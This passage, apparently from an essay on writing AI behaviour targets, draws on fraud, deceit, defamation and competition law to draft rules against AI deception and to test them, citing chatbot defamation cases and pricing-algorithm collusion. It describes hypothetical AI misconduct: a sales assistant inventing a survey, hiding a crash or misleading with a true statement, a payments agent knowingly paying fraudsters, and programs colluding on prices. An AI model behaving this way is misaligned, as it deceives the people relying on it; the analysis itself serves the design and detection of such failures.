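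Parliament responded by creating an offence of failure to prevent fraud in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. The offence has been in force since 1 September 2025. A large organisation commits it if an employee, agent or other associate commits a fraud that is meant to benefit the organisation or its clients. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. In the United States, a December 2023 bill by Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner, which Ayres and Balkin cite, proposed a similar structure for AI in finance. It would have made a person strictly liable for breaches of securities law unless that person had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

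Under the British offence, prosecutors do not have to prove the company's mental state, but they must still prove that the associate committed fraud, which requires dishonesty. An AI agent is not a person who can commit fraud, so the offence would probably not apply if an agent deceived customers without any human intending it.

The defence also has a drawback, because companies can't be sure in advance what counts as reasonable. An earlier offence of failing to prevent bribery has a similar defence of "adequate procedures". Skansen, a refurbishment firm with about thirty staff, relied on it in 2018, arguing that such a small business did not need elaborate policies. The jury convicted the firm, even though it had reported the bribery itself. This uncertainty can lead companies to buy long manuals that go unread, since a manual is easy to show to a jury.

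A developer could apply the structure to its own staff by holding a team responsible for any serious deception by its model unless the team can show it ran suitable tests. This would give the team a reason to look for deception, whereas a rule based on what the team knew would give it a reason not to look. But a model that passes every test may still be deceptive, so the team's successful defence should not be treated as a finding that the model meets its target.

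### Two rules for pricing algorithms

Competition law allows a direct comparison between a rule about a program's internals and a rule about its behaviour. Competitors are forbidden to agree to fix prices, and a court looks for some shared understanding between them, usually through evidence of communication. Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating, and their owners may not know it, so there may be no agreement for a court to find.

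In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning pricing programs that reward a competitor for keeping its price high and punish it for cutting the price, whatever the programs' owners intended. In his account, firms collude when they use such strategies. Courts look for communication between firms because they cannot see strategies inside managers' heads, but an investigator could examine a program's strategy by reading its code or by feeding it chosen prices and watching how it responds.

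In simulations published in 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues let two learning programs settle on prices above the competitive level, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in response, and then both prices gradually rose back. This intervention test gives good evidence of punishment in the situation tested, but it can't rule out punishment in untested situations. A tester must also distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, because any shop may lower its prices when a rival does. This requires estimating the price that would have earned the program the most if it had ignored the effect on its rival's later prices.

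Harrington's rule would also miss some high prices. Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved in 2024 that two programs can reach near-monopoly prices when each pursues its own revenue and neither contains threats.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), by Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang, takes the behavioural approach. It proposes that a regulator audit a seller's pricing data for regret, the extra profit the seller could have made by charging a different price while its competitors' prices stayed the same. A pricing program that competes well should have little regret over time. Suppose two petrol stations charge £1.60 a litre, and one pays £1.00 a litre for its petrol. The table shows what that station would earn in a day at three prices if the other stayed at £1.60.

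| Price per litre | Litres sold | Profit if petrol costs £1.00 | Profit if petrol costs £1.50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £1.55 | 1,800 | £990 | £90 |
| £1.60 | 1,000 | £600 | £100 |
| £1.65 | 300 | £195 | £45 |

At its true cost, the station earns £600 a day and could have earned £990, so its regret is £390 a day. If this continues for months, the station is either badly run or keeping its price high for some reason other than that day's demand. The audit doesn't show which, so a failure doesn't prove collusion, although a pass can establish that a seller's prices are consistent with competition.

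The last column shows a way to cheat. If the station convinces the auditor that its petrol costs £1.50, then £1.60 becomes the best of the three prices and the regret disappears. Hartline, Chang Wang and Zhang acknowledged this problem in a 2025 sequel and suggested that regulators limit the costs a seller may claim to what is reasonable for the industry. The auditor also has to know how much the station would have sold at prices it did not charge, so the 2024 method requires the program to try a range of prices and keep records. The sequel relaxes this requirement.

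Harrington's test identifies a reason for high prices if the investigator has the program and tries the right situations. The regret audit does not require anyone to understand the program, so it works equally well on a ten-line script and a large neural network. A regulator could audit every seller's data, then examine the programs of sellers that fail the audit or claim unusual costs.

### A behavioural floor with an internal-state rule above it

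An AI target can combine the two kinds of rule in the same way. A behavioural floor applies whatever the system believed or wanted. A rule about internal states covers conduct that the floor permits and helps to explain breaches of it. British law on fatal driving has a similar structure. Juries were reluctant to convict drivers of manslaughter, so in 1956 Parliament created the offence of causing death by reckless or dangerous driving and kept manslaughter for the worst cases.

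For the payments agent, the floor might require human confirmation before any payment to an account that is not on an approved list, and cap total payments at £20,000 a day. The upper rule would forbid any payment that the agent knows is unauthorised, and would treat the agent as knowing this if it avoided finding out.

| What happened | Floor | Internal-state rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent paid an unlisted account without confirmation, sincerely believing that it was listed | Broken | Met |
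| It paid a listed supplier although it knew the invoice was fraudulent | Met | Broken |
| It paid a listed supplier after suspecting fraud and choosing not to make an easy check | Met | Broken |
| It paid an unlisted account without confirmation, and the evidence about what it believed conflicts | Broken | Unresolved |

In the last case, the developer can still act on the breach of the floor, for example by blocking payments to unlisted accounts in software. It should record the mental element as unresolved, because counting it as either knowledge or innocence would distort later estimates of how often the agent does wrong knowingly. It should also track the share of breaches in which the mental element remains unresolved. If that share is nine out of ten, the upper rule gives the company little protection.

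A floor also stops innocent conduct, such as paying an emergency plumber at midnight when nobody is awake to confirm the payment. Better evidence about internal states would let the developer loosen the floor, but the developer should first work out how much damage the agent could do if the upper rule caught nothing. An agent that knowingly paid fraudsters on the approved list could lose £20,000 before the next day's accounts revealed it. If the company cannot afford that loss, it should lower the cap.

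## A worked draft of a rule against deception

A developer who wants a rule against deception can start from the tort of deceit. Since 1789, English courts have let people who lose money through a lie sue the liar. In a 2013 case that Maitland Chambers' *ECO3 Capital Ltd & Ors v Ludsin Overseas Ltd* summarises, the Court of Appeal listed four ingredients:

- The defendant made a false representation to the claimant.
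- The defendant knew that it was false, or was reckless as to its truth.
- The defendant intended the claimant to act on it.
- The claimant did act on it, and suffered loss as a result.

The court added that "intention to deceive" is only another way of describing the second and third ingredients. The tort includes the fourth because it exists to compensate someone. A developer can drop the fourth, since a model that lies to a user has still failed even if the user checks the answer. The second needs the most care, because "reckless" has a specific meaning in this tort.

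### Honest belief in *Derry v Peek*

In 1883 the directors of a tramway company in Plymouth issued a prospectus saying that the company had the right to use steam power instead of horses. In fact it first needed the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department. The directors assumed that this was a formality, but the Board refused consent for most of the line and the company failed. Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares relying on the prospectus, sued the directors. The Court of Appeal held them liable because they had no reasonable grounds for the statement.

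The House of Lords reversed that decision in *Derry v Peek* (1889). Lord Herschell held that a claimant proves fraud by showing that the defendant made a false statement knowingly, without belief in its truth, or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". "Careless" here means indifferent to the truth rather than negligent. He treated the third state as an instance of the second, because someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true has no real belief in it. The test is therefore whether the speaker honestly believed what he said. The tramway directors honestly believed their statement, though on poor grounds, so they had not committed fraud.

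Recklessness under the Model Penal Code requires awareness of a risk, but under *Derry* a salesman who makes up a figure is reckless even if he never wonders whether it is right.

Lord Herschell also complained of confusion between "that which is evidence of fraud, and that which constitutes it", which the House of Lords fell into seventy years later in *DPP v Smith*. If a speaker had no reasonable grounds for a belief, a court may conclude that he did not hold it, even if he now says he did. But if the court concludes that he did hold it, he did not commit fraud, however foolish he was. Parliament thought this left investors with too little protection, so in 1890 it passed the Directors Liability Act, which made directors liable for untrue statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds for believing them. The Act did not change the test for deceit, and LawTeacher's *Derry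 v Peek*, updated in March 2026, describes the case as still good law.

### Serious doubts in American defamation law

In the United States, a public official or public figure who sues over a damaging falsehood has to prove "actual malice". In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court defined this as knowledge that the statement was false, or reckless disregard of whether it was, rather than as spite.

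In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court explained what reckless disregard means. In June 1962 St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, read a union member's sworn answers aloud on television. The answers falsely implied that Herman Thompson, a deputy sheriff, had taken money from the head of the local union. Thompson won $5,000, and Louisiana's highest court held that St. Amant had been reckless because, among other things, he had not checked the story with people who might know.

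The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Byron White wrote that to prove recklessness, a claimant needs evidence that the defendant "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the statement's truth, and that failing to investigate as a prudent person would is not enough. St. Amant had known his informant for eight months and had verified other things the man told him. White conceded that this test might seem to put "a premium on ignorance", but thought that speech about officials needed room for honest mistakes. He also wrote that a speaker's claim of good faith is unlikely to succeed if he invented the story or took it from an anonymous telephone call. Justice Abe Fortas dissented because St. Amant had made no good-faith check.

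The English and American tests can give different results for a speaker who has no view on whether his statement is true. A man who invents a story without considering whether it might be true does not believe it, so he has the mental state for fraud under *Derry*. But he may have no serious doubts either, and under *St. Amant* jurors would have to infer doubts from his having made the story up. The English test suits a language model better, because a model can write a plausible sentence without assessing whether it is true.

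### Whose belief the AI cases have examined

In *Derry* the courts asked what the directors believed, and in *St. Amant* they asked what the candidate believed. When a chatbot composes the words, there may be no human who had any belief about them.

In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by a gun-rights group. According to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the whole complaint, it replied that it could not open documents. After he tried the link twice more, it told him that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. The complaint made no such accusation. Riehl realised this within about ninety minutes and did not publish the claim, but Walters sued OpenAI.

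Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on several independent grounds. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her order at length. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen ChatGPT's warnings and knew that it made things up, would not have taken the summary as fact. She also found that Walters had not shown what a careful company would have done differently. She wrote that calling OpenAI negligent merely because it knew its product made mistakes would amount to strict liability. Walters had also conceded that he suffered no actual damage.

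On actual malice, Cason found no evidence that "anyone at OpenAI" could have known this output would probably be false. This requirement is hard to meet when software composes the sentence on the spot. According to AEI, OpenAI had argued that nobody there was aware of the output before Riehl saw it.

A claimant who warns the company first has a better chance. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's chatbots falsely described him as a rapist and a convicted criminal. All 22 statements he complains of came after letters he sent to Google's legal department in the summer of 2025. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, decided on 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. She held that actual malice must be "brought home" to the people at Google who were responsible for the publication, so Starbuck will eventually have to prove, by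 clear and convincing evidence, what those people knew. She assumed for now that they might include the legal department.

Starbuck also relies on the chatbot's statement that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whom Google's executives disliked. Adams let him use it because, at this stage in Delaware, a claim only has to be possible. The statement would be poor evidence at trial, because the chatbot was describing other people's motives. The chatbot also said that it had told falsehoods about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google made a similar point about that statement, arguing that Starbuck's whole case is that the chatbot cannot be trusted about him.

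A Munich court ruled against Google without examining what anyone knew. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the ruling of 28 May 2026, which concerned an AI-written search summary that wrongly accused a publisher of running subscription scams. The court reasoned that Google had composed the summary, not just listed other people's pages, and controlled the system that wrote it. German courts can grant an injunction of this kind without proof of fault. Google is contesting the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

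Other disputes have produced less case law. In January 2026, a federal judge sent a Minnesota solar company's claim against Google back to state court because Google had tried to move it to federal court too late (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). By 15 November, 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026) had found no report of a ruling on whether Google had defamed the company, or of an appeal by Walters.

None of the judges needed to ask what the chatbot believed, and none did, because only the company could pay or obey an order. The *Walters* transcript does contain evidence about this, because ChatGPT said that it could not open the document and then reported what the document alleged. A human clerk who did that would have had no honest belief in the summary, and a developer testing ChatGPT against a rule on deception would want to know whether the same was true of the model.

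### Three drafts and four sentences about a car

A developer could write the rule in at least three ways:

- Draft A: Make no false statement.
- Draft B: Make no statement that you believe to be false, in order to be believed.
- Draft C: Make no statement that you do not believe to be true, in order to be believed.

Draft A has no mental element. Draft B corresponds to the first state in *Derry*, and Draft C covers all three.

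Suppose a used-car dealer's AI assistant answers a buyer's questions about a hatchback. Under the rule, the model believes a claim if it assigns the claim a probability of at least 0.9, and believes the claim is false if the probability is 0.1 or less. It has no belief either way if the probability is between those values.

| What the assistant says | The facts | Probability the model gives its claim | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
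| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It has done 42,000 miles." | A previous seller wound back the mileage counter, and the records repeat the false figure. | 0.95 | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| "It has never been in an accident." | The repair record in front of the model describes a crash. | 0.03 | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| "A 2019 owners' survey ranked it second for reliability." | The model wrote what sounded right, and there was no such survey. | 0.4 | Breach | No breach | Breach |
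| "It has had only one owner." | The owner was a driving school. | 0.97 | No breach | No breach | No breach |

Draft A treats the mileage error and the lie about the crash alike, although the error calls for better records and the lie for a different model. Compliance with Draft A also depends on luck. If a survey like the one the assistant invented had happened to exist, the same behavior would have complied.

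Drafts B and C do not require the statement to be false, so they cover more than the tort of deceit. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner sends his captors to a cemetery to look for his comrade, believing that the man is hiding somewhere else. But the comrade has just moved to the cemetery, and the captors shoot him. The prisoner would not be liable because his statement was true, but a developer has good reason to count such a case because he was trying to deceive.

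Draft B does not prohibit the invented survey, because a model that makes things up usually does not firmly believe they are false. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gives its best answer a probability of 0.97 on 800 of them, 0.7 on 150 and 0.4 on 50. Suppose it is also well calibrated, so that 70 per cent of the answers it rates at 0.7 are right, and so on. If it states all its answers flatly, it can expect 24 + 45 + 30 = 99 errors, and Draft B permits all of them. Draft C allows it to state only the first 800 flatly, with about 24 errors among them.

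Under Draft C, the model can still mention the other 200 answers. It can say "I think there was a survey, but I haven't found it", because it believes that claim about its own uncertainty. The strict standard is therefore less restrictive for a model than for a journalist, who can be liable for repeating a damaging rumour even with a warning attached. The model must state its doubt alongside the doubtful claim. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that Walters's lawyers compared OpenAI to a gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …". The comparison is too favourable to OpenAI in one respect, because the gossip marks a particular story as doubtful, while a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes applies equally to its best and worst answers.

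Draft C also removes the incentive to stay ignorant, because a model that avoids checking has no belief it may assert. But a model can still comply while holding firm beliefs on poor grounds, as the tramway directors would have. The developer therefore still needs its separate target for accuracy, just as Parliament needed the 1890 Act.

### The true statement that misleads

All three drafts fail on the fourth sentence. The buyer had asked whether anyone had driven the car hard. The assistant assigns a probability of 0.97 to "only one owner", but it might assign only 0.05 to "nobody has driven this car hard", the conclusion its answer is meant to produce.

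An English criminal case from 1931 involved this kind of statement. Lord Kylsant, chairman of the Royal Mail shipping company, had issued a prospectus in 1928 that accurately listed the dividends the company had paid each year. It did not mention that the company had been losing money on its trade for years and paying the dividends out of reserves built up around the First World War. A jury convicted him of publishing a false prospectus, and the Court of Criminal Appeal upheld the conviction because the true figures gave a false picture of the company's position.

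The rule therefore needs a second clause about the belief the model is trying to produce. It could read: "Do not say or leave out anything in order to give a person a belief that you do not hold to be true." The assistant breaks this clause if it mentions the single owner so that the buyer will think the car was lightly used.

"In order to" limits the clause to purpose. If the buyer had asked only how many owners the car had had, the assistant might answer "one", foresee the wrong conclusion and be indifferent to it, and the clause would not apply. Extending it to every misunderstanding that a model foresees would go too far, since even a simple explanation of gravity leaves a child with several false beliefs. A third clause can be narrower: "If you are practically certain that your answer will leave a person with a false belief that affects a decision they are making, correct it." The assistant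 would then have to mention the driving school, but someone explaining gravity to a child would not have to correct false beliefs that don't affect a decision the child is making.

### Evidence for each element

Draft C and the clause on misleading statements together have five elements, one of which is that no exception applies. The developer should decide in advance how to test each element and what to do when a test is inconclusive.

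| Element | What would count as evidence | What a failure looks like | Rule if the evidence is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model asserted the claim | The reply, read with the conversation before it | It says flatly that the car has never been in an accident | Record the wording as unclear and rewrite it |
| It did not believe the claim | Its answers to the same question when nothing is at stake; documents in its input; probe readings | It cites a survey whose existence it usually denies in neutral conversations | Require it to open a source before citing it, and count breaches as unsupported citations |
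| It aimed to be believed | Whether it makes the claim when being believed would gain nothing | It mentions the survey only to buyers who hesitate | Ask whether an ordinary buyer would take the claim as sincere |
| It aimed to produce a further belief that it did not hold | Its forecast of what the buyer will conclude; whether it names the owner when the news is good | It tells buyers about a retired teacher who owned a car, but not about a driving school | Keep a fixed list of facts to disclose about every car |
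| No exception applied | The instructions, and who gave them | The dealer told it to hide crashes | Assume that there was no exception |

Whether the first element is met can depend on what the speaker meant by a word. In *Akerhielm v De Mare* (1959), the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from overseas, held that a defendant is honest if he believes his statement as he understood it, even if a court would read it differently. The assistant might take "accident" to mean a crash in which someone was hurt. A tester can check how it uses the word elsewhere. If it calls every other dented car "accident-damaged", its narrow reading is probably an excuse.

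For the second element, a tester could ask the model in 50 fresh conversations whether the survey exists. If it answers yes in 20, a rough estimate of its confidence is 0.4, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50), or about 0.07. This leaves little doubt that the model's usual confidence is below 0.9, but something in the buyer's conversation may have changed it. The tester should repeat the question with everything the model had read before it made the statement to the buyer. A probe reading from when it made the statement would also help, if the developer kept one.

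The third element is hard to apply to the indifferent model that Draft C is meant to cover. If the assistant cites surveys to everyone, including buyers who have already signed, it may be adding them out of habit rather than to persuade anyone. A rule that required proof of an aim to persuade would then excuse it. The substitute question in the table, about how an ordinary buyer would take the claim, can be answered without a finding about the model's aims. A developer should record answers that fail only on this substitute as "unsupported statements", separately from deception.

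### Fiction, permission and opinion

Draft C, read sensibly, already permits fiction, because a novelist does not expect readers to believe that her characters exist. The target should still state the exception, since an automated checker that compares each sentence with the model's beliefs would flag every fairy tale. It should also define the exception's limits. If a mother asks for a bedtime story that teaches her son which mushrooms are safe to eat, the story can include a talking badger, but the rule should still apply to what it teaches him about mushrooms. Walters's lawyers drew a similar line in the brief described in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), arguing that people who use a research tool expect facts, not fiction or satire. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI had suggested that "probabilistic" outputs can never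 really count as statements of fact. A developer should not accept that argument in its own target, because the way a model picks its words does not affect whether a car buyer will rely on them.

Role-play works more like consent. In law, consent protects a defendant only if it came from the person affected and covered what the defendant did. A buyer who wants to practise haggling can ask the assistant to play a crooked salesman, and it may then lie to her about an imaginary car. If she stops the role-play to ask whether the real hatchback has been in a crash, her permission does not cover a false answer.

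The dealer cannot give permission on the buyer's behalf. This makes the draft stricter than OpenAI's October 2025 rule, under which a developer's explicit instructions could lift the ban on lying. The dealer could still tell the assistant not to discuss repairs, and the assistant could say that it can't help with that question. If it stayed silent to make the buyer think there had been no repairs, it would break the second clause.

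"A person" in the rule should include the intended readers of anything the assistant writes for a user. Suppose the owner of the hatchback asks the assistant for an advertisement saying that the car has never been in an accident. The owner knows the truth, so the assistant deceives nobody in the conversation, but people who read the advertisement may believe it. When the assistant writes in someone else's voice, the assertion is that person's, so the developer needs a companion rule against knowingly helping with a lie. Both rules would allow a debating speech, since the audience knows that the speaker has been given a side.

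A user may also ask for reassurance, as when someone waiting for test results writes, "Just tell me it's nothing." She has asked for the words, but she may well believe them, and believing them could stop her from going back to the doctor. The exception for requested statements should apply only if the user understands that the statement may be untrue.

The draft should include a rule for opinions rather than exempt them. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), company directors had misdescribed what they meant to do with money they were borrowing. Lord Justice Bowen held in the Court of Appeal that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", so someone who misreports his own intentions or opinions makes a false statement of fact. An opinion can also imply other facts. In *Smith v Land and House Property Corporation* (1884), the seller of a hotel called its occupier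 "a most desirable tenant" although the man was behind with his rent. The court held that when a seller who knows the facts better than the buyer gives such an opinion, he implies that he has reasonable grounds for it. California law similarly protects pure opinion but allows claims over opinions that imply false facts, according to Midpage's *Gavin C. Newsom v. Fox News Network, LLC* (2026).

An assistant usually has more information about its subject than the user does, so a seller is the right comparison. "This is the best value on the lot" should count as a claim that the assistant has compared the cars and rates this one highest. A tester can have simulated buyers ask about each car in turn. If the assistant calls every car the best value, it cannot believe all of those claims.
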